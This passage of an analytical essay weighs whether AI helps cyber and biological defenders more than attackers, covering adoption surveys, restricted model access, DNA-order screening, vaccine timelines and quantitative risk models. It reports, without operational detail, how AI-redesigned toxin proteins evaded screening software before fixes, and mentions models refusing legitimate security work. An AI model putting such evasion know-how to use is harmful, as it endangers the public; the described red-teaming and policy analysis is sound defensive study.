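More recent evidence suggests that this gap remains. In the World Economic Forum's survey, smaller companies, governments and non-profit organisations lagged behind large companies in using AI for security. A shortage of skills is a likely reason. Respondents most often cited a lack of knowledge or skills as a barrier to adoption (54%), followed by the need for human oversight (41%) and uncertainty about risk (39%). Among small organisations, 46% reported a general shortage of security skills, compared with 29% of large ones. Euronews (2026) likewise reports that medium and large EU firms that don't use AI often cite a lack of technical expertise.

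The surveys contain little about hospitals, schools or local government. Eurostat's 2021 survey left out health, education and public administration. It grouped water suppliers with electricity and gas companies, and about 3% of firms in that group used AI for security. The World Economic Forum reports on the public sector as a whole. In that sector, 57% of respondents cited a lack of expertise, and 23% said their organisation was not resilient enough, compared with 11% in the private sector.

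Even an accurate adoption rate would not show how much protection the tools provide. An organisation can buy a tool without letting it act, as Target did when it switched off automatic deletion of malware. A firm with an AI spam filter and a firm whose agent installs patches overnight would both count as adopters. Some organisations may also be adopters without knowing it, because suppliers often add AI to existing products in updates.

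Surveys would be more useful if they asked which actions an AI tool may take without approval and how many of those it took last month. Researchers could then match the answers to scanner records, such as Qualys's, to see whether organisations that let their tools do more without approval install patches sooner.

### Who has access to the strongest models

Some organisations can't adopt the strongest tools because developers restrict access. Anthropic began Project Glasswing with about 50 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each must first meet Anthropic's security requirements, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A clinic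 or a town council would not qualify on that basis, though it may use software from a partner that does. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a press report that the new partners are in countries friendly to the US, such as Australia, Germany and Japan.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August. According to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with fewer security restrictions, for work such as reviewing code and testing patches. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for authorised research into flaws and exploits. Applicants have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal statements about how they will use the models.

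A defender's access tier matters because models often refuse security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, the specialised model with Red access completed 95.0%, while the general model completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. These requests resembled attacks, so the test doesn't establish how useful Blue is for everyday defence. A defender who needs to confirm that a flaw is exploitable may need Red, the more restricted tier.

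OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces" by September. Because this figure includes workspaces, the number of organisations may be lower. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

Both companies also subsidise access for public bodies. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) describes Anthropic's offer to US states and other government agencies, which is limited to a group of 100 members. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and others with few security staff. It aims to have defenders use the money within six months. Split among 200,000 organisations, $1 billion would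 give each $5,000, enough to pay for a lot of scanning but not to hire someone to act on the results.

### Should large firms go first?

Anthropic's case for restricted early access depends on timing. In June it had no safeguards strong enough for a general release, and it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. Giving defenders the model first lets them fix flaws before attackers can find them with a model of their own. Starting with the makers of widely used software also helps customers who never had access, because one repair can protect millions of them.

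However, customers benefit only after they install the repair, and trailing-edge organisations do this badly. Anthropic reported that by May, one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Each patch adds work for customers and gives attackers a clue to the flaw. A clinic that is slow to install patches could therefore be worse off for a time because its supplier had early access, even if it is safer in the long run.

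The head start may also be short. Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, cites a finding by British and American government evaluators that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. Montenegro argues that if the gap closes, restricting access to the leading tools will become pointless. Attackers could use open models without approval while small defenders were still waiting for access to the leading ones. But small defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its own break-in.

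The case for putting large firms first is therefore strongest when they use the model to repair software that other people depend on. It is much weaker when a large bank uses the model to watch its own network, which mainly protects the bank and its customers and may lead criminals to attack organisations with weaker defences instead. Anthropic doesn't publish how much its partners use the model for each purpose, so readers can infer little from the number of partners about the benefit to everyone else.

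### From an account to a protected system

Defenders with access to an AI tool may still be unable to fix the flaws it finds. A small water utility with a Daybreak account, for example, probably bought its control software from a supplier. If the model finds a flaw in that software, the utility has to wait for a fix, like the owners of network devices that contain PHP. After Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, some owners of such equipment waited weeks, and others never got a fix because the manufacturer had gone out of business. Murphy and Stone therefore advise organisations to check a supplier's security record before signing a contract, while they still have bargaining power.

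The utility's lawyers may also have to decide whether its contracts allow it to test the supplier's software, and whether it may send data about its network to an AI company. Then someone has to connect the model to the utility's systems. Tools that list an organisation's devices or monitor its network are more expensive to set up than tools that review code, because they have to fit the organisation's own mix of equipment. Code review tools work in much the same way everywhere, since there are relatively few programming languages. Running a model continuously adds to the cost.

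AI tools also need permission to change live systems. OpenAI advises customers to run security agents in isolated environments without access to sensitive production systems. This is sensible because many organisations could not control an agent that went wrong. In a survey of 933 security decision-makers by Futurum, the research firm where Montenegro works, 55.9% had policies on AI use but lacked the technical means to detect or contain a compromised agent. Futurum's clients include security vendors, and it did not weight the sample to match any wider population.

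A person therefore has to test the fix and move it from the isolated environment to the pumps. Murphy and Stone recommend giving one senior person the authority to approve such changes and, in rare cases, to put them ahead of other business, an authority that nobody had at Equifax.

Any of five steps can stop an organisation from using a tool: access, contracts, legal approval, integration and permission. If 80% of organisations got past each step, and the steps were independent, only 33% would get past all five. The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows how a widely available tool can still protect only a minority of organisations.

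A model can also be useful without permission to change anything. In *Security Stagflation*, Atkinson, security chief of the US non-profit Center for Internet Security, cites an estimate that only about 7% of the flaws published in 2026 either are known to be exploited or have more than a 10% chance of exploitation according to EPSS. A model that reliably told the utility which flaws affected its equipment could save its staff most of the work of sorting through them. But if the model wrongly dismissed a dangerous flaw, staff would leave it open.

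Small organisations are likely to need people as well as software. OpenAI says access is useful only with training and support, and is testing both with MS-ISAC, a US centre that shares security information among thousands of public bodies, including hospitals, schools and utilities. MS-ISAC has charged for membership since June 2025, which may exclude some of the poorest organisations. *Local water utilities are under cyber attack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, which brings in volunteer hackers, are developing a security package that many small utilities could reuse.

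Some of the best protection for these organisations may not involve AI. Ellis (2026), in *Fragile Foundations*, describes a 100-day project, due to end on 10 December, to help "cyber-poor" suppliers of water, power and emergency care. Ellis writes that most of the fixes for the cyberattacks they face come from engineering. The manual controls Lohn mentioned would be one example.

### Liability and the Cyber Resilience Act

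Liability affects how willing people are to take these steps. An administrator is easy to blame if an update stops the pumps, but it may take months to discover that a delayed update let in an intruder. The organisation also rarely pays for the harm an intrusion does to its customers. Murphy and Stone propose letting people sue when an organisation loses their data after failing to meet a legal minimum of security. They concede that this would have less effect on small organisations, which may not know of the risk, and suggest that governments subsidise security audits for them.

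The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts pressure on manufacturers instead. Its timetable requires them, from 11 September 2026, to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are using. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Wider duties to handle flaws and supply security updates apply from December 2027.

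A 24-hour deadline for reporting attacked flaws gives manufacturers a reason to use AI to sort incoming reports and work out which products are affected. It gives them less reason to search for unknown flaws, because they don't have to report a flaw that nobody has attacked. The 24 hours start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of an attack, so a manufacturer that monitors its products poorly may have less to report. The duty to handle flaws, which applies from 2027, is probably a stronger reason to adopt AI tools for finding and repairing them. But the Act regulates manufacturers and sets no deadline for a hospital to install the patches they release.

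## Biological countermeasures: evidence from screening, vaccines and surveillance

The evidence so far comes from software, where a fix is a file that anyone can copy. Many biological countermeasures are physical. For example, a factory has to make each dose of a vaccine, and a nurse has to give it. Delay, adoption, detection, and the attackers' numbers and motives also matter in biology, but not always in the same way.

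### A test of DNA-order screening

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from companies. Many of these companies check who the customer is and use software to screen orders for genes from dangerous pathogens or genes that encode toxins. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began testing whether AI tools for designing proteins could be used to get past the software.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked on both attack and defence, much as a paired evaluation does. They used open-source AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing about 76,000 designs according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They ran the designs through four screening tools, which flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned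 ones. They then helped the tools' makers to improve the software.

Ticong (2025) reports in *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that one screening tool flagged only about 23% of the redesigned proteins. After the tools were updated, average detection rose to 72%. Integrated DNA Technologies, a supplier that took part, gives a figure of 97%. The figures appear to differ because the 97% covers only the designs most likely to work as the original protein does. Those designs are more relevant because a toxin must work to cause harm, and about 3% of them still escaped detection.

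The researchers used computers to predict which designs would work and made none of them in a laboratory. BountyBench counts an exploit only if it runs, but this test counted a design as a successful attack if the screening software missed it, so it probably overstates what an attacker could do. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make or use screening software, so they were partly evaluating their own fixes. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the updated tools largely held up under harder tests, two of them after further upgrades. They expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

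### From a fix to a screened order

On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had a first fix within one or two weeks. The team then extended the work from one toxin to the full set, and told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, around July 2024. A preprint followed in December 2024 and the full paper in October 2025.

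The public heard of the weakness more than a year after its discovery. Software maintainers would now struggle to keep a flaw secret that long, because attackers can use AI to find it from a rumour. The delay may have been safe here because few people were looking for such a weakness, although anyone with the same open-source tools could have found it.

It is harder to establish who installed the update. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says a patch was "distributed globally to DNA synthesis companies", but distribution doesn't show that companies installed it. The consortium has more than 40 members in ten countries, while *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. Even if every member installed the update, most suppliers would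 not have it. The members include some of the largest suppliers, so their share of orders is probably higher than their share of companies. Ticong also reports that some suppliers don't screen at all, so the update can't help them.

IFP opposes publishing a list of the companies that screen, because it would show an attacker which ones to avoid. Outsiders may therefore never see adoption figures as detailed as Qualys's figures for software patches. A government could still test suppliers confidentially and publish only the overall share that passed.

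### How much screening is enough

IFP proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% should recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught the order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid screening by ordering from one of them.

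IFP's own model also includes attackers who give up in advance and attackers who try again. In this model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefits grow quickly above 50–60%. The essay compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected.

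The comparison is weaker than it looks and fits poorly with IFP's model. If only 2% of cars have transmitters, a thief who steals 100 cars still has an 87% chance of taking at least one that does. Someone who needs DNA for a single attack may place very few orders, so 2% coverage would hardly deter them. Deterrence also depends on motive, and a person planning mass murder may not care about avoiding prison as a car thief does. Screening can still stop that person if the DNA provider refuses the order or alerts the police.

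### Who has to screen

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes US screening practice as a series of reactive steps since 2002, when scientists first built a virus from synthetic DNA. Private organisations had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, but its use remained largely voluntary for about two decades.

IFP's explanation resembles the one Murphy and Stone gave for neglected software security. A supplier pays for screening, while the benefit goes to everyone who might have suffered in an attack. Suppliers also think the risk is small, and if something did go wrong, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA back to the company that sold it. A supplier that screens can also lose business to a cheaper one that doesn't.

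On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with NIST-verified software, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

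The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, so NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to the whole market. Two pending bills could do this. NIST's duties also depend on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the money in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the rules apply to new DNA-making machines, while the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. Equipment already in use will be the slowest to change, as with unsupported routers.

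A US rule can affect suppliers abroad. IFP mentions a German supplier that adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. The EU has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, Britain has made mandatory screening a priority, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. China has about a third of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA, more than any other country, so wide coverage also depends on screening there.

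### From vaccine design to protection

If screening fails or an outbreak begins naturally, people need protection from the disease itself. Designing the COVID-19 vaccine from the US company Moderna accounted for little of the delay before people could get it.

| Date | Step | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design | 2 |
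| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Final-stage trial begins | 198 |
| 18 December 2020 | US regulators authorise emergency use | 342 |

A model that produced the same design instantly would have saved two days out of 342. But those two days don't include the years of earlier research on related viruses that had already taught scientists what such a vaccine should contain. For a less familiar pathogen, design could take much longer, so AI could save more time.

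Britain was the first country to authorise a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine, approving the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was released. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) announces a study, written with RAND Europe and the vaccine-funding coalition CEPI, of how armed forces and health agencies could work together towards this goal.

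Saving more than 200 days would require much shorter trials, and AI can speed up only parts of a trial. It can help researchers choose where to run one, prepare documents for regulators and find faults in a production process, but it can't make the immune system respond sooner. Moderna's volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the researchers had to wait until enough of the roughly 30,000 volunteers had caught Covid-19 to compare the vaccine with a placebo. The first analysis, in November 2020, was based on 95 cases.

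Developers can do some vaccine testing before an outbreak by trying prototypes against whole families of viruses. Regulators would already have safety data on a similar product when an outbreak began. They could also authorise a vaccine on less evidence, but that raises the chance of giving millions of people something that doesn't work or causes harm. AI predictions might reduce that risk if regulators had reason to trust them, which would take years of comparing predictions with trial results.

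The 100-day target covers the equivalent of the repair lag. The equivalent of installation lag is the time from authorisation to wide coverage, which was longer for much of the world. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, even though this was the fastest vaccine rollout in history. If those two years began with the first authorisation, on day 326, the whole process took about 1,050 days. Authorising a vaccine on day 100 would have shortened it by only about a fifth, but would still have saved many lives in countries that received doses early.

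### Few attackers and severe harm

Biological attackers seem to be extremely rare. Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). James Diggans, the company's head of biosecurity, contrasted this with the many people who try to break into computer systems and said the number seeking to misuse biology "may be very close to zero".

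Twist's figure covers only one company, which is known to screen, so a careful attacker might have gone elsewhere. But other evidence also suggests that attempts are rare. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. *Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening* mentions a mass murderer with training in virology who tried and failed to obtain a deadly virus in 1992.

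Herley's economic argument helps to explain why biological attacks are rare. Criminals want money, and an epidemic is a poor way to make it because nobody can control whom it infects. The remaining attackers are mainly people who want to kill on a large scale and states with weapons programmes. Endy told Ticong that too much attention to software flaws could distract from secret state programmes. Screening DNA orders would do little to stop such programmes because a state can make its own DNA.

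A record with no attacks is weak evidence that the risk is small. Even if the annual chance of an attack with synthetic DNA had been a constant 12% since 2002, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no attacks in those 24 years. The annual chance may also rise, since AI could help people who previously lacked the skill.

We could learn little about the most severe attacks even from a long record. Suppose an attack that would kill ten million people has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The average toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, but there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no such attack in a century. The software records, by contrast, contain thousands of attacks, most of which do limited damage. Software defenders can therefore learn from last year's losses, while defenders in biology have to decide how much to spend before there are any losses to learn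 from.

The same uncertainty affects estimates of screening's value. IFP cites an analysis that found mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on an assumed chance of attack, and the record is consistent with very different assumptions.

### False alarms and early warning

Because attackers are so rare, almost every alarm from screening software involves a harmless customer. The DNA may still come from a dangerous pathogen, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need it. Better detection of dangerous sequences therefore doesn't help a supplier tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker. Security analysts face the same problem when legitimate activity matches an alert rule.

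Suppliers also have to investigate the customer, which accounts for most of the cost. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* also identifies cost as a major barrier to adoption. If cheaper customer checks lead more suppliers to screen, they could improve security more than a few extra points of detection would. A paired test of protein design and detection would not measure this gain.

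Surveillance is meant to detect an outbreak that has already begun. Doctors may report an unusual group of patients, or a laboratory may test sewage for a known virus. These methods can miss a new pathogen that spreads before people feel ill. Metagenomic sequencing does not require the laboratory to know what to look for, because it reads a sample of all the genetic material in the sewage. Most of that material comes from harmless microbes, so the laboratory has to read a great deal of it to find a rare virus.

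Suppose, using invented numbers, that when 1% of a city's people are infected, one in every 100 million fragments of genetic material in the sewage comes from the virus. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments can expect to find ten from the virus. To find as many when only 0.1% of people are infected, it would have to read ten billion, at roughly ten times the sequencing cost.

The amount of extra warning depends on how fast the disease spreads. If infections double every three days, they grow tenfold in about ten days, so the extra spending gives ten more days of warning. If they double every six days, it gives 20. Those days matter when the target for a vaccine is 100 days, but they help only if officials act on the signal, and frequent false alarms could lead officials to wait for sick patients before acting.

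### Making doses and persuading people

Every dose of a vaccine costs money to produce, unlike copies of a software patch. Two doses for each of the world's eight billion people would mean 16 billion doses, which companies have to make, test, transport and often refrigerate. If a factory can produce only a billion doses a year, most people have to wait, however good the vaccine's design. Governments also have to pay for spare capacity between pandemics, when it seems to bring no benefit.

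That funding is not secure. In August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna makes. AI might lower the cost of designing a vaccine while governments cut the programmes that would test and produce it.

Doses then have to reach people. *Global health reform and last-mile integration*, from Gavi, the alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, calls this final stage the missing link in pandemic preparedness. Gavi's *The state of global immunisation in eight charts* reports that routine vaccination coverage is improving, particularly in lower-income countries. But routine programmes mostly serve children on a fixed schedule, whereas a pandemic vaccine may have to reach adults within weeks.

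A vaccine protects only those who accept it. By May 2023, two years after COVID-19 vaccines became plentiful in the United States, only about 70% of its people had completed the initial course. Some of the rest were young children, for whom the vaccines were authorised later, but many were adults who had chosen not to be vaccinated. A company can update its employees' laptops overnight without asking them, but vaccination usually needs each person's consent. A rushed trial or an unexplained AI design could make people less willing to give it.

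Unlike most software patches, vaccines can also protect people who don't take them. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak starts to shrink once two thirds of people are immune. Reaching that level with a vaccine that blocks 90% of infections requires vaccinating about 74% of the population. The COVID-19 vaccines didn't stop outbreaks this way because their protection against infection faded and the virus changed, although they continued to prevent many deaths. With that kind of disease, people who refuse the vaccine or can't get it remain exposed, like a clinic that hasn't installed a patch.

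## Risk models: whether a claim about balance needs a threat model

New AI models are often better than their predecessors at both exploiting and patching, so it isn't obvious which side a release helps.

### One release, opposite results

In the small model above, the expected loss from a flaw is x[(1 − p) + pL]. Here x is the exploit score, p is the patch score, and L is the share of systems that attackers reach before the owners install a working fix. Suppose a new AI model raises x from 0.3 to 0.5 and p from 0.5 to 0.9. The patch score has risen twice as much as the exploit score, so the release looks good for defenders. The expected losses are:

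- before the release: 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5L) = 0.15 + 0.15L
- after the release: 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9L) = 0.05 + 0.45L

After the release, defenders lose less to flaws that have no working fix, because there are fewer of them, but more to flaws whose fix users haven't installed yet, because attackers have more working exploits. These effects cancel out when L is one third, so the release helps defenders when L is lower and harms them when it is higher.

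With fifty attackers who each reach 0.1% of systems a day, L is one third when the median installation delay is about seven days.

| Attackers | Median installation delay | L | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43 days | 76% | 26% | 39% |
| 50 | 3 days | 18% | 18% | 13% |
| 1 | 43 days | 5.8% | 16% | 7.6% |

The number of attackers can reverse the result as easily as the delay can. If users take a median of 43 days, the release helps defenders only when there are eight or fewer attackers. The bad result in the first row doesn't depend on the simplified installation rate, because the loss still rises from 23% to 29% with the Qualys patching curve for 2025, which puts L at about 54%.

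The table assumes that the release doesn't change L. If the release also attracted fifty more attackers, the loss in the second row would be about 19% after the release, slightly more than before it.

### When the conditions don't matter

Some claims about balance hold whatever the attackers and defenders are like. For given scores, the loss is linear in L, so if a release leaves L unchanged, the change in loss is linear in L too. If that change has the same sign at L = 0 and L = 1, it has the same sign everywhere in between, so calculating it at those two values is enough to check whether a claim needs a threat model.

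The loss is x(1 − p) when L is 0, because every system gets a working fix in time if one exists, and x when L is 1, because no system gets one in time.

| Exploit score | Patch score | Loss at L = 0 | Loss at L = 1 | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 15% to 5% | 30% to 50% | Depends on conditions |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 15% to 20% | 30% to 50% | Attackers, always |
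| Stays at 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 15% to 3% | Stays at 30% | Defenders, unless L is 1 |

Any rise in the exploit score increases the loss at L = 1, however good the patches are. Anyone who claims that a model with a higher exploit score favours defenders must therefore say under what conditions. A claim that a model favours attackers sometimes holds under all conditions. If x rises from 0.3 to 0.5, for example, defenders cannot gain under any conditions unless the patch score exceeds 0.7, so the release in the second row always favours attackers.

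The third row could describe either a patching tool that is useless for attacks or a general model that attackers can't use. Project Glasswing tried to create the second situation by restricting access. But saying that attackers can't use a model is an assumption about attackers. Lohn distinguishes between AI that its developers control tightly, AI that they control only partly, and AI that has spread freely. If attackers obtain the model in the third row, the first row may become the better description.

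The two calculations also treat all losses as equal. Whether a criminal encrypts a clinic's files or a spy copies them, the attack counts as one lost system, although the clinic may care far more about the encryption. Comparing the harm requires knowing what the attackers want.

### Measuring the cost of a whole attack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes an evaluation that starts from real attacks. The researchers argue that defenders can't tell from a high score on a hacking challenge where to spend their money. They would instead measure how much AI reduces the cost of each stage of an attack. They compare this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods, and their basket contains seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-days. They chose these with the help of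 more than 12,000 records of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks.

To find the expensive stages of an attack, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. The experts estimated the days of work and other expenses each stage would require for a Google security specialist of average skill working without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

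| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools for the attack | 36% | 9 |
| Gathering information about the target | 19% | 7 |
| Pursuing the final goal, such as stealing data | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Three other stages together | 18% | 2 to 4 each |

An exploit score covers parts of the first and fourth rows. Even if AI made both stages free, the attacker would still pay more than half of the original cost. That share applies to unusually ambitious attacks, since the researchers picked cases with very high impact. A criminal who attacks hundreds of small firms with one exploit spends much less on studying each firm.

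Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now long out of date, 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection and identification but only about 6% on exploiting flaws, so a test of exploits alone would have missed what the model did best.

The framework describes attackers in much more detail than a paired evaluation does, but doesn't estimate their number or how quickly users install fixes. It treats defence mainly as a way to make attacks more expensive. That could supply the attacker's side of a cost ratio like Glaser and Kaufmann's, but someone would still have to work out what the defence costs.

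### From test scores to expected losses

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to turn scores into estimates of harm, starting with one step of one attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked security experts how likely a criminal group would be to create and install working malware after tricking its way into a large company. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% for a group without AI.

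The experts looked at five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. For each task, they gave a probability, assuming it was the hardest one the criminals' AI could reliably solve. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Seven experts answered every question. The researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

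SaferAI and its partners later extended the method to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, each with a named type of attacker, target and method. They range from amateurs who send phishing emails to a state that spies on a government. In each scenario, the expected harm per year is

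number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated these four factors for a world without useful AI, using incident reports, case studies and expert review. They then needed to know how each factor would change as AI got better at Cybench and BountyBench. No formula exists for this, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which explains the method, relies on expert judgement, as the nuclear industry does for some of its risks.

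Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Each expert gave about 50 sets of estimates, one for each factor at each level of AI ability. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons and revised their numbers. A computer combined the answers by repeatedly drawing random values from each expert's ranges.

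Because this took so much work, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the other eight scenarios. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

According to these models, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. Claude's stated reason for the decrease was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges were also narrower than those for a world without AI, and leaving out rare, very large losses lowers the average. The decrease may therefore be due more to the estimation method than to AI's effect on these attacks.

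No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. For ransomware, the estimates show more attackers targeting small firms but hardly any more targeting large ones. This fits Murphy and Stone's prediction about trailing-edge organisations, but the estimates are also based on judgement, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

The estimates are very uncertain. In the one scenario that both human experts and Claude estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in harm, in places more than ten times as large. Claude's probabilities were close to theirs, but its figures for attackers, attempts and damage were up to 70% lower. The experts also disagreed with each other far more about these quantities, which paired tests leave out, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

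Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

The biggest gap for a claim about balance is that the models don't include defenders' responses. The researchers left them out because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner. The results therefore estimate what attackers gain if defenders don't change what they do.

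### Adding defence to the estimate

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation and then tests how much defence could change it. It divides cybercrime into ten types of attack and five tiers of attacker. For phishing that steals login details, for example, it assumes 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which gives $80 billion. The ten types add up to $500 billion, which matches an outside estimate of the world's yearly losses. The plausible range for those losses is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

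They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. Almost three quarters of this comes from low-skilled mass attacks, against which they believe defenders' AI is most mature. Their main estimate ignores defensive AI, so they recalculated it with defenders preventing part of the added harm from mass attacks:

| Share of added mass-attack harm prevented | Total added harm per year |
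|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | About $18.3 billion |

Every total is far above $1 billion, a reference level Anterola and colleagues borrow from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. Their main estimate stays far above that level even if they start from $100 billion of yearly losses instead of $500 billion. They therefore make a firm claim only about public access. Whether access for vetted customers would stay under $1 billion depends on figures they chose themselves, such as how often criminals would get through the vetting.

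This is a careful way to handle uncertain inputs, but it doesn't settle who gains overall. The table reduces only the harm that AI adds. Defenders with the same model could also prevent some of the $500 billion in losses that would have occurred anyway. Preventing 14% of those losses would cancel out the entire $67.9 billion. The calculation leaves out this benefit, so it can show that attackers would do a lot of extra harm without showing that the world would be worse off.

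For biology, Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number. They divide an attack into stages, some of which depend mainly on information and others on physical work or practical skill. AI may help much more with the information stages. Suppose, with invented figures, that it raises the chance of getting through those stages from 20% to 80%, and that the chance of completing everything else is 0.1%. The overall chance then rises fourfold, from 0.02% to 0.08%, but is still tiny. How much that increase matters depends on how many people try and how many could die, and the researchers estimate neither.

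Developers have nevertheless made claims about balance in this area. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's view that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm with weapons such as biological ones, and that there is no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. That may be right, since vaccines still take months to test and make. But the claim would be easier to check if the company gave a range for the number of attackers and said which defences it had considered.

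### Guesses, old assumptions and convenient attackers

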